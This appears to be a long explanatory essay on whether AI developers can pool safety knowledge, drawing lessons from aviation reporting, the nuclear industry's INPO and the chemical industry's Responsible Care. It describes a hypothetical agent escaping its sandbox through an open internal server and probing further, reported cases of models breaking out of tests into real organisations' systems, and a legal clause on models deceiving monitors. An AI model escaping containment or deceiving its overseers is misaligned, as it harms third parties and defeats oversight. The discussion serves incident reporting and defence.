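# Can safety knowledge be pooled across AI developers without becoming a compliance checklist?

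## What does it mean to pool safety knowledge, and when is the result only a checklist?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. By testing their models before and after release, these companies learn how the models fail, how people attack them and what harm the models could help someone do. Much of this knowledge would be useful to their rivals, who build similar systems and face many of the same attackers. Pooling safety knowledge means passing it between companies, whether through a public database, a members' club, a report to a government, a shared library of methods or a written standard.

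Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical companies and hospitals have for decades had ways to share news of accidents and near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. For AI, such arrangements are new and patchy. The World Internet Conference, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Experts seem to want more sharing. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked just over 20 specialists and officials what would do most for the security of AI, information and incident sharing came second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states.

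Setting up a system does not guarantee that anyone learns from it, though. A company can submit every required report without changing what it does.

### What one company knows that another needs

Knowledge of a flaw is the clearest example of safety knowledge that developers could pool. A jailbreak, for instance, is a way of wording a request so that a model drops its safeguards, and wording that works on one company's model may well work on another's. A company may also know about an attack, such as who has been trying to steal its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how. Or it may discover a dangerous capability, such as its newest model being able to give real help with making a biological weapon, some months before a rival's model has the same capability. The rival would like to know now, because it has to decide what to test for.

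The Frontier Model Forum is the non-profit through which leading US AI developers exchange information on frontier risks. In March 2025, its members agreed to share what they know about flaws, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

Pooled safety knowledge can include reports of failed safeguards, such as a filter, monitor or sealed test network that a developer wrongly believed would hold. Rivals often rely on similar safeguards and have no particular reason to doubt them until someone else's fails. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that failures show how and where protective measures break down, and that a developer can revise its own safety policy in response to what another reports.

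Finally, developers can share methods that worked, such as a set of test questions that reliably catches a problem. They like sharing these because it makes them look competent. But it is easy to share a method without the reason for it, which gives other developers only an instruction to follow.

### Who tells whom

Five channels carry most of this knowledge, or could.

- An incident database is a collection of incident records open to search. Editors or software gather the records from news stories and public submissions, and anybody can read them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and MIT's AI Incident Tracker among the public ones.
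- An information-sharing body passes warnings among its members, usually in confidence. In cybersecurity the common form is the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which the firms of one sector run for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum does something similar for frontier AI.
- A mandatory incident report goes from a company to a public authority when an event meets a definition in law. Whether anything then reaches other companies depends on the authority.
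- A practice repository holds methods, test sets, templates and guidance. Contributors put in what has worked for them and users take out what they need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions jailbreak collections and evaluation datasets of this kind.
- A common standard is a written account of what a competent developer should do. Companies, officials and outside experts negotiate the text, developers follow it, and auditors or customers may check.

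The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted rated an open hub of security tools and guidance, in effect a practice repository, as the most cost-effective item on their agenda, but did not place it in their top ten for importance. That seems about right, because a repository is cheap to build and useful to newcomers but unlikely to contain what the leading companies most need to learn from each other.

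The terms are used inconsistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* defines incident reporting broadly, to include near misses, security breaches and threat intelligence, shared with whichever parties need them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the term "adverse event reporting" for a system in which developers and users, some of them legally required to, send reports to a government, which combines them and shares them back to help industry and regulators coordinate. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that blending different activities in this way produces badly designed systems, and divides the field as follows.

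| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an event, within a set period | At once, as soon as somebody has identified the incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the event |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping authorities aware and able to oversee | Containing the damage and repairing it |
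| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the people affected |

Sharing depends on trust, so companies will tell their rivals less about near misses if doing so also creates a duty to tell a regulator. Reporting depends on a threshold that everyone interprets the same way. A duty to report also doesn't ensure that the recipient has the staff to act on the report.

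The Frontier Model Forum concludes from this that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses. This conclusion suits the Forum's members, who are the companies that would otherwise have to file the reports. It also doesn't follow from the definitions, since a law could require near-miss reports and keep them apart from penalties. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite proposal, from the researchers Dixon and Frase, to make reporting of all incidents and near misses compulsory. That would mean more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports. The three-way distinction is useful whichever side is right.

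### One escape, five channels

Suppose a developer, Company A, is testing an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The agent is given an ordinary programming job inside a sandbox, a computer environment meant to have no outside connection. The job needs a software package that the sandbox lacks. The agent discovers that a forgotten internal server will forward its requests to the internet, downloads the package that way, and then starts looking at what else it can reach. After forty minutes, an engineer notices the traffic and shuts the run down, and nobody is harmed.

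Company A's staff close the path and spend a week working out what happened. This incident response yields three findings that any other developer could use immediately. A routine update had opened the server. The monitoring software covered the agent's commands but not network traffic. The agent had mentioned the server in its written reasoning well before using it, but nobody was reading that reasoning.

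An incident database would most likely record nothing, because no journalist knows about the event. If the story did get out, whether it counted as an incident would depend on the definition in use. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database accepts an alleged "near harm event" and the AIAAIC Repository takes public events that could have caused harm, but the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm. The public entry would give a date, a company and a one-paragraph summary, but it would almost certainly leave out the update, the monitoring gap and the unread reasoning.

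The law would probably not require a report either. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, covers loss of control of a model only where it causes death or injury. One clause of SB 53 applies before any harm occurs, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Company A's agent used an open path and hid nothing. Had it deleted log entries to cover the download, Company A would have had to decide whether this showed a "materially" greater risk and, if so, notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. Any notice would go to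 officials, not directly to Company B.

The information-sharing body looks like the best fit. The escape exposes a weakness and bears on model autonomy, which the Frontier Model Forum counts among its capabilities of concern. Company A could circulate all three findings within days to the security engineers who run the other members' sandboxes. The findings would not reach non-members, including smaller developers, most foreign ones, outside testing firms, and the public. Company A may also leave out the embarrassing parts, which tend to be the informative ones.

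In a practice repository, Company A might share a short program that searches a sandbox for open paths before each test. Companies that had never heard of the escape would benefit. But they wouldn't know why the program checks internal servers so thoroughly after an update, so they would struggle to tell when it no longer suited their set-up.

A standard comes last, perhaps two years later, with a requirement such as "developers shall verify the isolation of test environments". It reaches the most companies, including those that would never join a group for sharing safety knowledge. But it omits nearly everything Company A learned, and a manager can satisfy it with a form signed months earlier.

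### A checklist is not the problem

It would be unfair to blame checklists for that form, because a checklist in the proper sense is a memory aid, and a good one condenses pooled knowledge. *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* traces their wide use to a 1935 aircraft crash that killed two expert pilots after nobody released the gust lock, a device that holds an aircraft's control surfaces still on the ground. Boeing then gave its pilots written checklists, which pilots everywhere now use to avoid such omissions.

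*Implementation of checklists in health care; learning from high-reliability organisations* explains that lists help because people are bad at remembering to do things after a delay or an interruption. Staff may read each item and then do it, or do the work from memory and then check it against the list. In both cases, the list guides decisions without dictating them, according to *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*.

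Box-ticking means completing a required safety step in a way that completes the record but does not change the risk. People can use the same checklist carefully and as a box-ticking exercise on the same day. Datt (2024), writing as a practitioner about operating heart-lung machines, admits in *The checklist checkup & checklist fatigue* to sometimes not paying the checklist proper attention, especially when there is plenty of time.

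*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes "safety work", activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits, forms and meetings, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury itself. Rae and Provan argue that because prevention is so hard to measure, evidence of activity takes its place. In Company A's case, the signed form is safety work, while the safety of work depends on whether the server is still open, which someone can learn only by checking it.

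### How a pool fails

Sometimes no company contributes. The Frontier Model Forum names the usual fears of regulatory penalties, legal liability and loss of competitive position. Company A's lawyers advise it to wait, and it never reports. A year without reports is hard to interpret, because the companies may have had no trouble or may have kept quiet about it.

A pool can also fill up with unusable material. An important warning may be lost among hundreds of trivial ones, or each contribution may be too thin. For example, "agent exceeded permissions, issue resolved" accurately describes Company A's escape but doesn't help Company B. The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's reporting template, which leaves most detail about causes to a final report, with the OECD's framework, which includes detailed causal categories from the start. Open questions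 with too little guidance may produce empty answers, while detailed questions may require facts the company doesn't have yet. Short deadlines make this worse because engineers will guess if they must explain a failure before finding its cause.

The hardest failure to notice is when contributing becomes the goal. Companies count what they submit, the authority publishes how much it received, and the numbers go up. Health care is the standard warning. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae recalls the hope hospitals took from aviation, where somebody finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft and the whole industry acts on it. Reporting systems spread through hospitals, but major disasters later revealed widespread failures to understand and respond to the incidents staff had reported. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, 52 health workers described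 shortcomings in how their organisations handled reports, and their most common complaint was that a report rarely leads to any concrete change. Because this small group included only people with a complaint, their accounts can't show how common the problem is, but they do show how the failure looks to staff.

### The test

All of this suggests a simple question to put to any channel: does something learned in one company change what another does?

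A case from July 2026 counts as pooling safety knowledge. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents and halted all such tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the internet and got into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic then urged other developers to carry out the same review.

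The technical causes had little in common. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection left open because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, so a fix for OpenAI's flaw would not have helped Anthropic. Knowing that such a thing could happen did help, because it was enough to make people look for it.

The news also spread by public announcement, after a breach of another company's systems. Company A's escape hurt nobody and would produce no announcement. A pool would have to prove useful for unannounced events like that one.

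The test requires a change in conduct, not fewer accidents, so a company can pass it by copying a rival's bad idea. It is also hard to apply from outside, because developers seldom explain why they altered a procedure. But it rightly counts checks that find nothing to fix. If Company B hears about the escape and searches its own sandboxes, the pool has worked even if they are all sealed.

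## How did aviation get people to report errors, and did flying become safer?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses in US aviation since 1976. The reports come from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The system exists because one airline learned from a near miss that the others never heard about.

### The warning before TWA 514

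On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 was flying through cloud toward Dulles Airport, near Washington. A controller told the crew they were "cleared for the approach". They took this to mean they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only nearer the airport. The aircraft flew into a mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United learned of this through its anonymous reporting programme and warned its own pilots. But there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, wrote in its report on the crash that the warning might have spread in time if people had felt free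 to report the earlier incident.

The NTSB also found that the US Air Force and TWA itself had told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots could misinterpret the phrase "cleared for the approach". FAA witnesses nevertheless testified that they had not known of any potential misunderstanding. A new reporting system could pass United's warning to other airlines but could not make a regulator act on warnings it already had.

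In spring 1975, the FAA invited people to send it safety reports. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who reported a mistake might be giving it evidence for a penalty. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program" (quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). By August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and it had researchers who studied human error. The FAA agreed to pay for the system, which opened in April 1976.

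### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and climbs above the altitude a controller assigned. Nobody is hurt, and perhaps nobody else notices. The pilot describes the mistake on a form, online or on paper, which has a strip at the top for the pilot's name and contact details.

Two analysts screen the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Analysts are active or retired pilots, or retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. If part of the account is unclear, an analyst can phone the pilot, which would be impossible if the form were anonymous from the start.

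NASA then makes the report anonymous. Staff stamp the identity strip with the date and return it to the pilot without keeping a copy. They also remove any other details that could identify the people involved, and destroy the original report once the analysis is complete.

The pilot has good reason to keep the stamped strip. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, so long as:

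- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them in enforcement, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with names attached. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

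When a report points to a hazard that somebody could fix, the analysts send an alert to whoever is responsible. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the FAA to correct a discrepancy between two of its charts. These changes are small, but they meet the previous section's test because a problem that confused one crew gets fixed for every later crew.

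Most reports don't produce an alert. NASA sorts all reports into broad categories, then selects some to code in detail and add to a public, searchable database. It also prints extracts in a monthly newsletter. Researchers use the reports to study recurring problems, and NASA says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

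The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In June 2026, it received 11,992, nearly half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). NASA issued 35 alerts that month, or roughly one for every 340 reports. Since 1976, the system has received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts.

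The growth in reports does not show whether flying became safer or more dangerous. More reports could mean more hazards, more flights or more willingness to report, and NASA does not verify what people send. ACSF, a safety body for charter airlines, says its own reporting data show where risk is concentrated but can't yet show how much it has changed (ACSF, 2026).

NASA also has no authority to order a fix. Its August 2026 newsletter includes a controller's report on an approach to Teterboro Airport, near New York, where small aircraft can legally cross the path of descending jets without talking to anyone. The controller wrote, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years."

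### From single reports to pooled flight data

A pilot's report covers what one person noticed. In the late 1990s, the US industry began working on hazards across all airlines at once, after 13 major fatal accidents killed 841 people in 30 months. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within 10 years. In 1997, the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to meet that target. In AeroSafety World (2007), Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described how CAST worked.

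CAST started with the kinds of accident that killed the most people. One was "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, as the crew of TWA 514 did. An analysis team set out the sequence of events in 10 well-documented crashes of this kind and listed everything people had done wrong or failed to do. The team proposed remedies for each problem, 106 in all, and scored how effective each remedy would be.

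A separate team then judged how practical each remedy was, based on cost, technology, timing, public acceptance and whether airlines could adopt it "without a lengthy regulatory process". That last criterion is sensible for a voluntary group that wants to act quickly, but it counts against remedies for hazards that only a new rule can fix. The remedies that passed became a short list of projects, each with a plan of who would do what, by when and at what cost.

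No law requires members to adopt the projects. Each organisation sends senior people who can commit it to action, and every member is expected to support any agreement CAST reaches. Discussions are confidential, and CAST cannot share sensitive data without the owner's consent.

Studying crashes reveals hazards only after people have died. About ten years after CAST began, the FAA and the industry added the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which looks for hazards in ordinary flights. Airlines contribute readings from their aircraft's data recorders and reports from their employees. MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, holds the data, keeps each airline's contribution confidential and calculates the combined results. By 2018, the contributing airlines accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations, according to the FAA's *Out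 Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

One problem they found was with terrain warning systems, which alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that some alerts seemed wrong or overcautious and that pilots were starting to discount them. ASIAS analysts worked out what triggered the unnecessary alerts, CAST adopted two fixes, and reports of nuisance alerts fell. A single airline might have attributed the same complaints to its own pilots or equipment.

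FAA inspectors are supposed to check that each airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify, and they can watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not give inspectors access to national trend information from ASIAS that could have improved their oversight. The FAA also lacked a robust way to prioritize requests for analysis.

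### How much of the improvement came from sharing?

Flying in the US became safer. The FAA reports that deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% over the 20 years to 2018. It is much harder to tell how much of that drop came from sharing safety information.

The figure most closely tied to CAST is an 83% fall in US fatality risk between 1998 and 2008. The FAA attributes this to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", but doesn't explain how it calculated the figure.

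Matthews does explain an earlier estimate, a 73% reduction in risk by the end of the government's 2007 fiscal year. CAST's analysts scored each past accident for severity, estimated how far each project would have reduced the risk of that accident, and tracked how widely airlines had adopted the project. As a simplified example, suppose a crash scores 100 points, a better cockpit warning would have had a 60% chance of preventing it, and half of all aircraft now carry the warning. The analysts would count about 30 points as removed. The 73% is therefore a modelled estimate of how much past risk the fixes should have eliminated, based on the judgements of CAST's own analysts. It is useful for choosing between projects, but rather circular as proof that CAST worked, because it assumes the fixes were as effective as the analysts judged.

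Actual deaths fell, but almost every US airline took part, so there is no control group of similar airlines that stayed out. CAST also began just after an unusually bad run of crashes, so some improvement was likely anyway. Its baseline of accidents from 1987 to 1996 reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

Technology and training were improving over the same years. The president of the Flight Safety Foundation calls terrain warning systems "one of the key contributors" to the decline in fatal accidents. Airbus, which sells aircraft, credits technology and a positive safety culture in *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents 2026* (2026). These explanations overlap with CAST's, because some of its projects got airlines to install better equipment. CAST probably made good fixes spread faster, but the 83% doesn't measure that effect.

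### What pilots could not report: the 737 MAX

Pilots and airlines can report only the hazards they are in a position to see. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had let MCAS act on the reading of a single sensor and had not described the software in the pilots' manuals, so pilots could hardly have reported concerns about it.

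Boeing had a commercial reason to downplay MCAS. If the MAX handled like older 737s, airlines would not have to pay for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training was required. In 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The evidence was in Boeing's own messages, test results and contracts, so more reporting by airlines would not have revealed it.

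Airline reporting had one chance to prevent the Indonesian crash. The day before, a different crew on the same plane met the same fault and managed to land. Their written report left out important details, and the plane flew again the next morning. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines worldwide how pilots should respond to the fault, but the model stayed in service while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

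A frontier AI developer is more like Boeing than an airline, because it designs and tests its product and knows things about it that customers cannot discover.

### Warnings that nobody put together

On January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that reporting systems had already been receiving an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. Some of the reports described helicopters flying above their recommended altitude.

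Flight-tracking data indicated the same thing, but the people who could have used the data knew little about them, and some of the systems were not used to track close encounters before the accident. There was also no standard definition of a close encounter. One system recorded 390 a month, counting each time an aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Another recorded 65.6 a month within 1,000 feet and 5.6 within 500 feet. In March 2025, the NTSB's chair announced 15,214 events over about three years, FlightGlobal reported, but Price later said that the initial and subsequent estimates conflicted.

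The FAA requires airlines to share information about hazards with outsiders, but its guidance for its own air traffic service did not require this. A working group on helicopter traffic had proposed changes to the route, but nobody adopted them. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) named the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. It also criticised both the FAA and the Army for not sharing data proactively. Fifty years after TWA 514, the US had several channels for such warnings, but the FAA had again failed to act on them.

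### What made reporting work

Pilots report partly because it benefits them. The waiver goes to the person who made the mistake, who usually knows the most about it, and the 10-day limit gives them a reason to report while the details are fresh.

People who report errors also need to trust the recipient. They trusted NASA at the start because it was independent, but independence isn't the only way to gain trust. Since the late 1990s, the FAA has run its own voluntary programmes that don't punish people for honest mistakes. In 2017, an airline crew used one to report that they had landed on a taxiway. They explained that they could see only the taxiway lights, and it turned out that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. A crew afraid of losing their licences might have said less, leaving the runway dark for the next crew.

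People don't report errors when trust is missing. Price described a fear of retaliation for raising safety issues in the FAA's air traffic service. Army crews took little part in voluntary reporting, and the Army's own system had no record of near misses around the airport, although its helicopters had been involved in some.

The number of reporters also helps, because one pilot's report is hard to pick out among nearly 12,000 a month. A handful of frontier AI developers may not be able to give each other that protection. The analysts have also done the same work as the reporters, so they can recognise a serious hazard in an awkwardly written account and know what to ask on the phone.

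Reporting a hazard is of little use unless somebody has both the power and a reason to fix it. FAA inspectors can put pressure on an airline that ignores a known risk. The NTSB has less power over the FAA because it can only make recommendations. It sent the FAA 33 recommendations after the Washington collision, and by September 2026 it had judged 11 of the 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*).

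## When do safety clubs run by an industry make their members safer?

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to police each other. US nuclear operators set up a safety club after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and US chemical companies did the same after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The nuclear club probably made its members safer. The chemical club may have prevented some accidents, but its members cut pollution no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly.

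### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began escaping from the reactor. An instrument wrongly indicated that the reactor had too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and closed a second valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its core was unharmed.

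Within months, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. The engineer wanted the company to send new instructions to every plant that used its reactors. The company had not sent them by March 28, 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. As with United's near miss before the TWA crash, the people who needed the warning worked for a different company from the one that had it.

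Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to study how the US nuclear industry changed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Officials told Rees that before the accident each nuclear utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the utilities could see that one badly run plant might turn the public and the government against all of them. The presidential commission on the accident recommended stricter regulation, and also that the industry set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

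### What INPO does

INPO's simplest job is to review events at every US plant and warn other operators about those that could happen elsewhere. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by GAO, Congress's auditor, describes an example that also involved relief valves. In February 1990, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, was drafting a notice about wrongly set valves at three plants, but dropped it because INPO issued its own warning first.

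The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sometimes skipped a safety notice when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety group, had already issued a warning about the same problem. This was efficient, but it left the public without a notice to read, because INPO's warnings are confidential. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 12 such cases in two years and recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already issued a warning.

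INPO also inspects plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the process in 2011, when it considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. Every two years, a team of about 20 people studies each site's data for two weeks, then spends two weeks there. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They watch the plant's operators handle emergencies in a simulator and examine maintenance, training and how the plant deals with its own mistakes. INPO avoids writing its reports as checklists because it wants to discourage operators from merely complying.

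INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities in a private room and shows them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 means the plant shuts down, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, in front of everybody, INPO congratulates the plants that got a 1. One chief executive said the meeting got the industry's entire leadership "focused on the poor performer".

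Highly rated plants also pay less for insurance, which the utilities buy from a company they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. No operator had tried this by 2011.

Under the rules GAO described, NRC inspectors had to read INPO's report on their plant but could not keep a copy or base regulatory action on it. Operators could therefore be fairly frank with INPO without giving the NRC evidence it could act on. But INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

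Peer pressure failed for years at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, until a shutdown ordered by the regulator made ignoring it costly for the company. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the company's response didn't satisfy it. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

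### Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

US nuclear plants did become safer. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s. It credited INPO with part of this, but it had only before-and-after figures, and the NRC was also tightening its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no similar US plants outside it to compare. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how the industry's attitudes changed, but they can't replace that comparison.

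INPO also had failures, and the most alarming was at Davis-Besse. In March 2002, workers there found that acid leaking from cracked fittings had eaten a hole about the size of an American football through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick remained, and it was never meant to hold the reactor's pressure. Staff had been replacing air filters clogged with rust since 1999. The leak had lasted for years, so INPO must have evaluated the plant while it was going on.

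This time the plant's owner had been warned. Another plant had found similar cracks in early 2001, and that August the NRC asked operators of vulnerable plants to check for them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner asked for more time, and the NRC let it run the reactor until mid-February 2002.

Davis-Besse had been through a similar delay before. GAO recounts that in 1979 the NRC recommended an extra pump for the plant's backup water supply, then gave the owner time to consider alternatives. In the mid-1980s, before anyone had installed the pump, a series of failures knocked out the supply. An NRC team had inspected the plant the summer before, but it looked at management controls and missed the danger. The NRC then started sending inspectors to examine the equipment itself.

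The Deepwater Horizon commission notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting too gently. The group also questions whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. The Davis-Besse case makes that criticism hard to dismiss, although the NRC, which the industry doesn't run, was just as willing to wait.

### Responsible Care, a club without inspectors

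Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's US trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices.

The codes set out what companies had to organise but didn't set specific targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could meet it by redesigning a factory or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, the chief executive signed the form, and nobody outside checked it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company, but by the time of the first large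 study it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested two theories. Optimists thought a club could work without penalties, because members would shame laggards, absorb new values and copy each other's best methods. Pessimists expected bad companies to join so they could hide among good ones (adverse selection), and members to do less than they had promised because nobody could tell (moral hazard).

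King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, and 130 to 160 of those companies were members. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies from the start, as the pessimists predicted. They also improved more slowly after 1990, but the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. This test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. King and Lenox call the finding that members did worse "weakly supported".

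A second test compared each group with its own past. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. The programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it, which then had to clean up, and this could explain the gap. Neither result is evidence that joining made a company cleaner.

The companies that joined may still simply have been those that found pollution hardest to cut. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to rule this out by using reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. That pressure does not directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant's pollution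 changes when Dow joins for this reason, the programme is a likelier cause.

Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel more than three years of progress. The method assumes that a company such as Dow doesn't apply what its engineers learn in New Jersey to its plants in Louisiana, which seems doubtful. The estimated effect also varies. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found increases in only some versions of the analysis. But none of this work found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

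### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

That number is probably too high. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides show that members' plants actually had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The main model implies that without the programme they would have had about 4.3, nearly four times the rate at non-members. Members may well have run more dangerous plants, but that is a large difference to infer. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. A simpler method, which matches each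 member's plant with a similar non-member plant, estimates a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so some reduction seems plausible.

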